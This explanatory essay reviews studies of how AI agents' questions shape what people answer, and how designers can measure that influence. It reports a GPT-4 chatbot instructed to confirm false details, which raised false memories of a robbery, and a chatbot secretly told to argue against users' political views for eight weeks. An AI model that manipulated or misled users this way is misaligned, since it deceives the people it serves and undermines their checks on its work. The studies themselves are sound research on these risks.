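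Asking someone to focus on one feature influences her attention, which can change her answer. Suppose movement A scores 1 higher than movement B for distance from the laptop but 3 lower for height above the table. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who weighs both features picks A 12% of the time, while someone who considers only the laptop picks it 73% of the time. If the agent treated the laptop-only answer as her overall preference, it would underestimate how much she cares about height. Merker and colleagues avoid this by changing the human model along with the question. When the robot asks the user to focus on the laptop, it treats her answer as evidence about the laptop alone. The request doesn't favour keeping the mug near the laptop or away from it, so it isn't a leading question in the sense used here.

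Narrowing attention still has a disadvantage. In simulations with one unclear feature, explanations helped most during the first few questions, and then the results got worse. The robot kept learning about that feature but learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. Some participants also disliked the restriction. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all of them. People didn't rank the versions with explanations significantly higher.

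The researchers gave everyone the same goals, so the study can't show whether directing attention changes what people want. They also told the robot which features were unclear. A robot that had to work this out itself could direct people's attention to the wrong feature, and would then miss what it might have learned from their answers about the right one.

### When a chatbot asks leading questions

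The clearest experiments on leading questions from chatbots concern people's memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera at the spot where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. A fourth group skipped these questions. The researchers tested everyone's memory of the five false details afterwards and again a week later.

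| How people answered the questions | False details remembered at once | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot that commented on the answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions doubled the rate of false memories even in a plain survey. The scripted chatbot's result did not differ significantly from the survey's, so the experiment provides no good evidence that people are more suggestible just because a chatbot is asking. The GPT-4 chatbot led to significantly more false memories than either. It had instructions to confirm false answers, and it often repeated the false detail and explained why it was important. When one person doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records, and the person later reported having seen one.

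In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 180 people, chatbots that slipped false details into a conversation also increased false memories.

Feedback may also matter with ordinary assistants, which often confirm an answer and build on it. If someone half-heartedly agrees to a summary and the assistant praises the choice, she may become surer that she wanted one. This is an extrapolation, because the GPT-4 chatbot was designed to reinforce mistakes, and because a wish can't be checked against a recording the way an answer about the car can be checked against the video.

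### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an agent that steers people over many conversations has a large effect on their views. The 3,160 participants, all registered voters in the United States, first used the researchers' own chatbot platform for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

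| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This rarity doesn't fully explain the weaker effect, because even among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversations.

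Users of the covert version were slightly more likely than other users to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other users did, as in the study of clarifying questions.

Political opinions are an imperfect comparison for what someone wants from a task. A covert persuader has to wait for its subject to come up, but an agent that asks a clarifying question chooses the subject and gets an answer every time. A political argument also matters only if its effect lasts until people vote, while a leading question about whether someone wants a summary or a full report affects the result as soon as the agent starts writing. Velez and colleagues found larger effects when the persuader had an opening to raise its subject in the day before the final survey than when it had one in the week before. This comparison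 was not randomised, but it fits an effect that fades quickly.

People may also have firmer views on politics than on sweaters or smart locks, where they often form a preference during the conversation. The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be fairly easy to change, but participants already had a position for the chatbot to argue against. The open conversation also differs from a clarifying question, because people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A clarifying question is also always on the subject, but it is brief and looks like help.

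### What a designer can measure

Planted faults test whether people still check an agent's work. A designer can have an assistant ask questions of some users but not others, then compare how many faulty replies each group accepts. The test should also include correct replies, to show whether people have become worse at spotting faults or more accepting in general. In the experiment with planted faults, the gap between acceptance of correct and faulty replies was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Answering questions made people more accepting in general but barely changed how well they told good replies from bad. The designer should also plant faults both in matters the assistant asked about and in others, since an average would hide the difference between them. In a live product, the assistant would have to reveal each planted fault before anyone acted on it.

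A designer can test people's beliefs about the agent by asking what they think it has learned and comparing their answers with what it has actually learned. The sorting task did this with the cup that the robot could never learn about. Two other useful measures are how many unnecessary questions people answer before they let the agent work alone and how many times they let it start too soon.

Leading questions are harder to detect, but one approach is to inspect their wording. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer, includes instructions for scoring the interviewer's questions against the transcript. A question counts as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. These criteria would flag the question about the robbers' car and the chatbot's praise. They would also flag a shopping assistant that explains that shallow treads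 slip on wet rock before asking about boots, although the user may need that information.

The alternative is to compare answers, which doesn't require knowing what each user really wants. If users randomly receive either a neutral question or a reworded one, any large difference between the two groups' choices must come from the wording. In the earlier example of the summary and the full report, the difference would be 70 percentage points.

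Comparing two answers from the same person is less straightforward, because people are inconsistent even when nobody is steering them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings of the kind developers use to train chatbots. In one, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, and another version of it 0. Wording can't explain all of this inconsistency, because in the other set someone rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

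To measure how much a question's wording affects people's answers, a designer needs to know how often people change their answer when the wording stays the same. If 20% change their answer when the same question is repeated and 35% when it is reworded, the rewording accounts for roughly 15 percentage points. Discarding people who answer inconsistently would be risky. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such people gave lower harm ratings on average, and that removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

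Asking again later shows whether an answer was a passing reaction. An answer that changes within a week is a poor basis for a decision that will last for years. But a stable answer may still be the result of steering, since the false memories that the GPT-4 chatbot encouraged were just as common after a week. In the group that hadn't answered the misleading questions, false memories nearly doubled over the same week, which reduced the gap between the groups from 26 percentage points to 16. Without that group, the chatbot's effect would have seemed to hold steady. A designer also has to follow up with people who were asked a neutral question to find out how much of a later answer comes from the original question.
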